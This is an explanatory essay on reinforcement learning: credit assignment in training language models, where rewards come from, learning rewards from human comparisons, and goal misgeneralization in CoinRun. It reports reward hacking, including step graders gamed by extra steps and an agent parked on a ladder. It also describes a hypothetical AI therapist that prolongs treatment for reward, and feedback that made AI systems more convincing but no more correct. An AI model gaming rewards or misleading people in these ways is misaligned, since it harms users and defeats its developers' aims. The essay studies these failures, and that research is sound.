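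Not all eight models followed this pattern. In four of them, including both that also process images, the first phase was short or missing. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, became more certain about routine steps, but its planning never became more varied, and its performance stalled and later got worse. A Llama model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers varied its planning from the start. This contrast suggests that a model's training before reinforcement learning matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues describe the planning layer as "inherited" from pretraining, the earlier training on human text.

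As further evidence, Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, classify the errors in failed answers. Planning and strategy errors decreased more than other errors. In one model the other errors did not decrease at all, which is hard to reconcile with a first phase in which routine steps improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that better routine steps didn't produce correct answers in that model because the strategy was still wrong.

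The list is an imperfect measure of planning, since it also contains "so", "but", "now", "thus" and the heading "## step". Wang and colleagues expect a planning phrase to be common across solutions but rare within each one, yet the steps they describe measure only how many solutions contain it. The results hardly changed when a random 30% of the phrases were removed, so they don't depend on a few particular phrases. But if the list tracks something other than planning, such as a wordier style, the remaining 70% would track it too. Longer answers also have room for more kinds of phrase, so the rise in variety may partly reflect their length.

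### Extra credit for planning tokens

If better planning drives the later gains, planning tokens should perhaps get more credit. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called HICRA, which changes the advantage of each planning token to:

A + 0.2 × |A|

HICRA raises the advantages of planning tokens and leaves those of execution tokens unchanged. With two correct answers out of eight, a planning token gets 0.90 instead of 0.75 in a correct answer, and −0.20 instead of −0.25 in a wrong one. HICRA does not divide these advantages by the standard deviation.

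HICRA did better than GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons on text problems, covering five models and six tests. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olympiad | 72.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
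| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6 points equals about two more solved, though Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

HICRA encourages the phrases on the list even when they make no difference, so these gains don't show that the phrases improve reasoning. A planning phrase that appears once in each of the eight answers gets 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = 0.6, whereas GRPO would give it 0. A phrase in one correct answer and four wrong ones gets 0.1, even though the answers containing it are correct less often than average. In this example, GRPO favours a phrase if more than 25% of the answers containing it are correct, but HICRA's threshold is about 18%.

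Wang and colleagues intend this effect because they want the model to explore more strategies. When they encouraged uncertainty about every token, accuracy stagnated, so it seems to matter which tokens get the extra credit. A more direct test would give the same extra credit to equally common phrases unrelated to strategy.

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* instead considers operators, brackets and variable names the most critical tokens for correctness, because a small error in one of them can invalidate a whole solution. It considers general vocabulary less critical. Both views may be right about different failures, since a solution can fail because of an algebra slip in a good strategy or because the strategy itself is bad.

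### New abilities or better choices?

If the planning layer comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning may only make a model choose more often what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 40%. But pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model had a 92% chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts and the trained model has none.

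According to Zhang and colleagues, Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when both have many attempts. Yue's team concluded that current training mainly makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training can create new abilities by combining simpler ones. For example, suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It would then succeed about four times in 100,000 attempts, so a run of 256 attempts would almost always contain no successes. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model gets the whole solution right 36% of the time. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since before training the model could already do every step, but the whole problem was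 out of reach in practice.

Cai and colleagues tried to increase the share of problems that models can solve within 256 attempts (pass@256). In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts each problem needed, then chose 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit. The model learned from a teacher's written reasoning for these problems, then trained with GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment supports the claim that GRPO alone struggles with problems the model never solves, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do by itself, because the teacher supplied some of the missing reasoning.

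Pass@k is also a rough measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 256 attempts will sometimes reach the right one by faulty reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite studies that consider the reasoning as well as the final answer and reach more optimistic conclusions about reinforcement learning. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve.

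### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined what Qwen3-4B-Base gained when they trained it with GRPO. Training raised its success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The first test was whether training had merely sharpened the base model's preferences. Power sampling does this without training, by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become about 84% and 16%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling raised the success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain. More of its answers ended in repetition or without a result, so the sampling method may be partly responsible for the lack of consistent gain.

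In the main experiment, both models ranked candidates for each new token, given the same preceding text. If their top-ranked tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled the token from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the success rate rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to about 90% of the gain from training.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". When the base model began with this word and got no other help, it reached 13.2%. When it also took its own first choice, instead of a random one, wherever the two models disagreed, it reached 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on which token the trained model chose.

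Inserting self-checking words by fixed rules made the results worse. One rule added "Wait" wherever the base model was about to start a new heading after a formula, and the success rate fell to 4.5%. Another added "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per answer on average.

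These results suggest that the trained model learned when a check is useful, along with many choices unrelated to checking. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 correct answers with borrowed tokens, all to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings, pauses or similar signs of reflection. Unlike the fixed rules, HICRA still lets the model choose where to write a planning phrase. But the failure of the rules shows that a planning phrase in the wrong place can do harm.

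Zhang and colleagues also gave the models up to 256 attempts at each problem:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the first two columns, the trained model's lead is gone after 256 attempts, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues described. Compared with the trained model, the combination kept more of the base model's variety and did better. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

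The evidence suggests that most of the gain came from selection, since the base model wrote 96% of the tokens and could evidently complete the solutions. The trained model's selections included options that the base model ranked below its top choice. A few of the borrowed tokens were numbers, some of which may have supplied part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to show that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce. They studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the results might differ for much larger models or longer training.

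### Credit for single steps

Many researchers are trying to replace the single grade with separate credit for each step. VinePPO, for example, estimates values by Monte Carlo sampling. It has the model finish a partial answer several times and uses the share of correct results as the value of the text so far. If 3 out of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step and 8 out of 10 succeed from just after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success by 0.5. The step gets credit for that increase even if the final answer is wrong.

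Sampling continuations from each token replaces the critic's prediction with a measurement, but it takes a lot of computation. Ten continuations at each of 5,000 tokens would mean generating 50,000 continuations. Other methods sample only at the boundaries between steps, so an answer with 20 steps would need about 200.

A process reward model is a separate network that grades each step. To train one called Math-Shepherd, researchers sampled continuations from each step and labelled the step as correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Once trained, the model can grade new steps without further sampling.

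Grading each step can also lead to reward hacking, like the points for targets in the boat race. Suppose one answer has three good steps, each graded 0.9, and another has the same grades plus a fourth step graded 0.1. The second answer has the higher total, 2.8 against 2.7, despite the bad step. Zhang's survey describes a method called PURE that values each point in an answer by the lowest grade from there onwards, instead of the sum. At the start, the two answers would be worth 0.9 and 0.1.

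Researchers disagree about what should earn a step more credit. Yu and colleagues favour reasoning that is unusual for the model. They average the network's internal numbers over answers with the same result, and give more weight to passages that differ from this average. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how a small change in each token's probability would affect the reward. Their method did better than GRPO in all four settings they tested, but the rewards came from models of human preferences, not from checkable answers.

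Zhang's survey warns against treating all these measures as the same. To measure what an action contributed, a researcher would have to return to the same state, try a different action and compare the results. A grader that predicts success or recognises unusual reasoning may still improve training, but it doesn't measure the action's contribution.

### Long tasks with tools

Credit assignment is harder when a language model works as an agent, acting over many turns by running code, searching the web or using other tools. In one software-repair set-up that the survey describes, agents used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the task fails because of a wrong choice on turn 3, GRPO assigns the same blame to every correct action that followed.

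Monte Carlo sampling is also harder to use when the model acts on files or websites. Finishing a maths answer in ten different ways only requires feeding the same text back to the model each time, but repeating turn 40 of a software task requires restoring every file and running program. A web page may have changed, and a purchase may be impossible to undo. Single steps are also harder to grade, because it is often unclear during a task whether a search or a click was useful.

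Logs alone may not show which action deserves credit. Suppose an agent uses one search tool on weekdays and another at weekends, and always succeeds. The weekday tool might work every day and the weekend tool only at weekends, or the weekend tool might work every day and the weekday tool only on weekdays. If the log doesn't record the day, it looks the same in both cases, so no calculation from it can show which tool is better. The survey proves this for an abstract example with the same structure.

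Several methods therefore estimate values without repeating the task. AgentPRM trains a critic to value whole turns using the temporal-difference error, as TD-Gammon did for backgammon positions, and reports needing about an eighth as much data as Monte Carlo labelling. SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent won't have, such as the correct answer, but only during training. HCAPO has a language model review a finished task and predict what other actions would have led to, so its estimates are only as accurate as those predictions.

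Without finer credit, training can leave an agent repeating the same safe behaviour. The survey describes experiments in which agents that received one grade per task fell into this pattern, which the researchers call an "echo trap".

*HiPER* (2026) assigns credit separately to an agent's plan and to the actions that carry it out, similar to the division between choosing an option and following it. In its experiments on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a small language model completed 8.3% of the tasks before training with a standard prompt, but only 2.9% when told to plan first. The researchers suggest that the model was not good enough at following instructions. After reinforcement learning, agents generally did better with the planning instructions than without them.

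## Simulated foragers and human feedback, or where rewards come from

In every case so far, people chose the reward before training began. Tesauro used the result of a backgammon game, and DeepSeek used a check on the final answer. Training then changes the values and policies only in ways that should bring more of the chosen reward. Animals learn from rewards too, but nobody wrote a reward function for them. For many tasks people give language models, nobody knows how to write a reward function, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements.

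Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their simulated creatures inherited two neural networks. One chose the creature's actions, and the other scored every situation. The scoring network stayed the same for life, while the action network learned from its scores. An action became more likely if the score rose after it and less likely if the score fell.

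Creatures whose inherited scores taught them useful behaviour lived longer and had more offspring, which inherited similar scores, so nobody had to tell the creatures what was good for them. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) call such an inborn evaluation a motivation system and argue that it has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. Pain is a familiar part of such a system. Many injuries that reduce an animal's chances of reproducing also hurt, so the animal learns to avoid them.

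### Fitness and reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. They separate fitness from reward. Fitness, F, is a score for a whole life, such as the number of meals an agent has eaten. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life in which the agent learns from r, and E is the average over many lives in different environments. Reward functions can therefore adapt to what the environments have in common, while each agent learns the details of its own.

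The obvious candidate is a fitness-based reward, given exactly when the agent's fitness rises. The search includes this function, so the optimal reward must be at least as good. Whether it can be better depends on the agent and its world.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, food was in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent gained 1 point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. With some other reward functions, the agents spent far more time not thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

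### Playing with empty boxes

Singh, Lewis and colleagues went further in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. It could move, open a box or eat. A closed box normally contained food, but once the agent opened it, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

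The agents learned by Q-learning, and the boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which gave a number to each combination of hunger and open or closed boxes. In the harder version of the experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food in the first 10,000. These were the most successful rewards:

| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
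|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the fitness-based reward, every step of the first half earned −0.01, whatever the agent did. With the best reward, opening a box reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 for one step. That was enough for the agent to learn to reach and open the boxes, although they were empty. When food appeared, the agent started eating at nearly its full rate. Agents with the fitness-based reward first had to discover that boxes contained food.

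The agent opened boxes in the first half because the search had found a reward function that gave opening them a high value, though someone watching might say that the agent was playing.

The higher reward for eating while both boxes were open led the agent to run back and forth and eat from both, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Running was better because an open box took ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually took fewer. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make this so.

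Agents that got a small penalty for being hungry did much better than agents that got 0. The penalty made the table's near-zero starting entries too high, so these agents explored, as the pricing programs with optimistic initialization did.

### A forager that keeps returning to the same place

The other experiment used a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

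This agent planned by counting what had followed each action in each state, using the counts as a model of the world, and working out the best policy under that model after every step. But the state included only the agent's position, its hunger and whether it was on the worm's square, not where it had already looked.

If the agent found its first worm in the top corridor, for instance, its model recorded that going there led to food. The next worm was always somewhere else, but the state didn't show that the agent had just emptied the top corridor. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food, and planning with it could keep sending the agent back there.

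They then searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action earned 0.49 after two steps and 0.98 after 100, which kept the agent moving through all three corridors.

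| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only (fitness-based) | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| For eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what the researchers were counting did worst, and planning did not help because it relied on a flawed model.

### Why limited learners benefit

With unlimited time and a state that included everything relevant, an agent rewarded only for fitness could learn the policy with the highest fitness. Rewarding a step on the way to food can help when an agent lacks the time, as the boxes agent did, or the information, as the forager did. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but a creature without that understanding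 does better if it also values eating and sex.

Potential-based shaping can't replace such rewards because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The policy that looked best under the forager's model kept it from finding food, so the forager needed a lasting change in policy.

Singh and colleagues built both worlds and decided which features a reward could depend on. They also searched for rewards by computer instead of simulating evolution. The experiments therefore show that a reward for play or exploration can increase fitness, but they don't show that curiosity evolved for this reason.

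Separate evidence suggests that curiosity is inborn. In experiments, hungry rats have explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys have pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned reward loses its effect unless it keeps predicting the original reward. The appeal of exploring doesn't fade in this way, which suggests that the animals hadn't just learned that exploring leads to food. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about where it leads.

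### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

An animal with inborn rewards still has to learn what predicts them. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. With no discounting and a step size of 1, the first temporal-difference error is:

δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1

The value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the cheese produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now comes when the mouse hears the sound, because the mouse did not expect it and it has a value of 1. If the cheese doesn't appear, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

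In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal this error. In recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired when the animal unexpectedly received juice. Once a cue reliably preceded the juice, they fired in response to the cue instead. If no juice followed, their activity dropped at the moment the juice was due.

Dopamine does not always carry information about value. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported on mice that had to respond to different sounds with different movements. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine signalled how far the mouse's action differed from the expected one, regardless of reward. The signal strengthened the link between a sound and the movement that usually followed it. In the researchers' models, it couldn't teach the task by itself, but it could stabilise what the mouse had already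 learned from reward. An animal may therefore repeat an action partly because it has often done so before, regardless of the action's value.

Neither signal explains why juice or cheese is rewarding in the first place.

### Reward as a smaller distance from a goal

A program that plays a video game receives its points through a channel separate from its observations. An animal has only its senses. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the brain has to work out what it is worth, which also changes with hunger. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* (2019).

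They build on an older theory in which the brain compares the body's present state with a desired one, called a setpoint. Reward is the amount by which an action reduces the distance between them:

reward = distance before − distance after

With two needs, the distance can be √(hunger² + thirst²). Suppose an animal is 2 units from its setpoint for food and 5 from its setpoint for water, which gives a distance of 5.39. One unit of food reduces it to 5.10, for a reward of 0.29, and one unit of water reduces it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.91. Once the animal has drunk enough to bring its thirst down to 1, a unit of food is worth 0.82 and a unit of water 0.24.

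If d₀ is the distance at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances after each step, these rewards add up to a return of:

G = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γ d₂ + γ² d₃ + …)

The starting distance is fixed, so the agent gets the highest return by keeping the later distances small. The rule differs from potential-based shaping, with minus the distance as the potential, only in that shaping would multiply the distance after each step by γ. Everything in the return except d₀ would then cancel, so the agent would have no reason to prefer eating to starving.

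Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also form setpoints for money, status or a career. A student who wants to become a lawyer can choose actions that bring her closer to law school without comparing all her possible futures.

Juechems and Summerfield cite as support a study in which people collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how far each choice corrected the imbalance, not how many animals the person had. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that both animals were ultimately worth money, so the task did not involve separate needs. They also accept that pleasure can guide behaviour without any need, as when hungry animals drink sweetened water that has no nutritional value.

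### Learning a reward from human choices

Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers have no score to use as a reward either, so they often ask people to make comparisons. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains the standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. People see two short clips of a program's behaviour and choose the better one. For language models, they usually compare two answers.

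A network called a reward model then learns to predict the choices. It gives each step a reward and adds up the rewards in each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the two totals, R_A and R_B, are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A second program is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

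The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, but they often consider what is likely to happen next. In Van Roy's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward only for reaching a treasure. If it doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both totals are 0, and the formula predicts that people will choose at random. But they are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. To predict those choices, the reward model has to assign rewards to squares near the treasure, which have a high value but no actual reward.

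*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward model trained on human choices can learn the value function instead of the reward. Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step, ending in states s₁ and s₂. A person who considers the future will choose between them according to the difference in value, v(s₁) − v(s₂), but the reward model is trained as if the choice reflected the difference in reward, r(s₁) − r(s₂). With enough such comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

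### When a means becomes an end

Rewarding an agent for reaching promising states can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though the reward points it in the right direction. Marklund and colleagues show this with a world of three states. In the first, the agent waits and earns nothing, and its attempts to leave succeed only occasionally. The second is on the way to the goal. The agent loses 1 point each time it is there, but it can stay indefinitely. The third is the goal, where the agent receives a large reward and is sent back to the first state.

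Suppose that the goal earns 100 points and that an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time, so the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points. Now suppose that the reward model is right about everything except the middle state, which it gives 5 points instead of −1. The average rewards per step are:

| Policy | True reward | Learned reward |
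|---|---|---|
| Go round to the goal each time | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the learned reward will stay in the middle state forever. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because staying is the better policy whenever the learned reward is above about 0.99.

Mixing a small amount of value into the learned reward is enough to cause such an error. An agent that starts in the middle state skips a wait of 100 steps, each worth about 0.97 points, so the middle state has a value about 97 points higher than the waiting state. A learned reward that was 97% true reward and 3% value would give the middle state about 1.9 points.

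The mistake does so much harm in this world because the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay in a promising state that earns less than the average reward. In CoastRunners, finishing the race was similarly hard to repeat and hitting targets was easy, though the points came from the game rather than from human judgements.

Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment reported in 2018 by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high while the agent was climbing, which suggests that the reward model had learned value instead of reward.

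They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward model trained on their sessions might reward each short success. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the AI therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

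### Separating reward from value

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a remedy in 2024. Their formula for predicting choices scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + v(s_T)

Both r and v are learned from people's choices. In the treasure example, the higher value of a square near the treasure can then explain why people prefer a clip that ends there, so the square needs no reward of its own. But Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error ruins the result.

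The result also depends on what people are judging. Suppose their feedback measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, which is the action's advantage under the best policy. In the three-state world, moving on from the middle state has an advantage of 0. Staying has an advantage of −1.97, because it loses 1 point immediately and another 0.97 by delaying everything else by a step. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will move on. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Brad Knox and colleagues, who found that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policy, but that agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated it.

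The thirst penalty in the experiment by Singh and colleagues also rewarded a means (drinking) rather than the end (eating). It helped because they tested each reward function by letting an agent learn from it for a lifetime and counting its meals. A penalty that made the agent keep drinking instead of eating would have scored badly. Standard training of a reward model tests how well the model predicts people's choices, but not what an agent will do after learning from it.

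### Can every goal be written as a reward?

All these methods assume that a suitable reward exists. Sutton and Barto assume that a single numerical reward can express any goal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a bolder claim about what an agent can learn from reward. They argued that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence.

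In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis holds, giving five conditions on a person's preferences. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and the preferences must not be circular. A preference must not reverse when both prospects are mixed with the same chance of a third, or when the probabilities change by a tiny amount. The fifth condition requires preferences to be consistent about delays.

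Real preferences can break these conditions. Many people would rather have £3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of £4,000, but would also rather have a 20% chance of £4,000 than a 25% chance of £3,000. Let a and b be the rewards for £3,000 and £4,000, with 0 for getting nothing. The two preferences then require:

a > 0.8b

0.2b > 0.25a

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8b > a, which contradicts the first, so no pair of rewards fits both choices. The economist Maurice Allais described such preferences in 1953. A designer may have good reasons to want a program that gives extra weight to certainty, though some would call these preferences a mistake.

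In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) mention another exception, where a person can't compare the alternatives at all. They also object that even if one number could express every goal, the hypothesis doesn't explain where an agent's reward comes from.

Hamidi and Deacon base their alternative on evolution, which has produced flight, sight and hearing without weighing them against each other in a formula. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Some computer algorithms similarly keep any solution that meets a minimum requirement and encourage variety among the solutions, without aiming at a fixed target. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that a comparable selection process in the brain could give an animal new reward functions during its life, though they acknowledge that this process is still hypothetical.

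This criticism applies more to the idea of maximising than to the use of a single number. A reward could express the goal of survival by giving a program 1 for surviving to reproduce and 0 otherwise. But a species can meet that requirement in many ways, and evolution doesn't have to find the best one.

### Reward as evidence

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward corrects the agent's values and is also what the agent is supposed to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that a single thing can't play both roles in people. If the inborn signal we get from food, sex or pain played both roles, love and science would only be ways of producing more of it. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading.

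Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward instead comes from reaching goals we have acquired. We would then need to explain how we acquired those goals, because learning needs something to aim at, and on this view the goals are supposed to provide it.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence. The brain estimates a quantity he calls basic value, and a reward signal provides information about it, much as light on the retina provides information about distance. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting anything. A signal from a wirehead's button would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause.

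Temporal-difference learning still works on this account. With a table of values, the estimates converge to the right values even if the signal is noisy, as long as it is correct on average. They don't converge to the right values if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

The proposal leaves open what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that motivates us in proportion to its size, and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He doesn't describe an experiment that could distinguish his account from the others.

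Developers could similarly treat human feedback as evidence about what people want, not as the thing to maximise. Van Roy imagines a genie asking King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, whether he really means food as well. But more evidence of the same kind wouldn't have helped the agent on the ladder if people consistently preferred clips in which it climbed. Those choices are misleading about reward unless the agent or its designer takes into account that people were also judging what would come next.

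## CoinRun, where the agent learned a different goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and then moved the coin. The agent ran past the coin to where it had been during training.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the designer meant the reward to teach. It differs from reward hacking because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the training reward, while the boat that circled in the lagoon scored well on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment as its example of an AI model drawing the wrong lesson from its training data. It contrasts this with an experiment in which feedback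 made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In that experiment, the feedback was an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the player starts on the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game.

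Langosco and colleagues trained a network on the image alone, using PPO. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills. But it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

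An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that switched at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that treats the coin as invisible, so the coin may have had some influence.

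The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels made the agent run past it much less often, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar improvement when the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The agent could then find coins throughout the level, including in areas where it had never seen one.

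The original training levels already varied in their layout, enemies and obstacles, but never in where the coin lay.

### Corners, colours and keys

The same team built three other tests from similar games. In the first, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

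In the second test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so position gave no clue. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there. This is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, and the rewards in training were the same for both goals.

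In the third test, each key opened one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward later, like the key in the three squares. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was already carrying.

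### The policy and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues also tested what PPO's critic, which estimates the return, had learned from CoinRun. They showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference to them. A saliency map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

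The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so if the policy had learned the same goal, the agent would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through.

The critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Nobody could have noticed the difference during training, because every successful level ended at the wall. After training, the policy chooses actions without the critic, so the mismatch between them can persist indefinitely.

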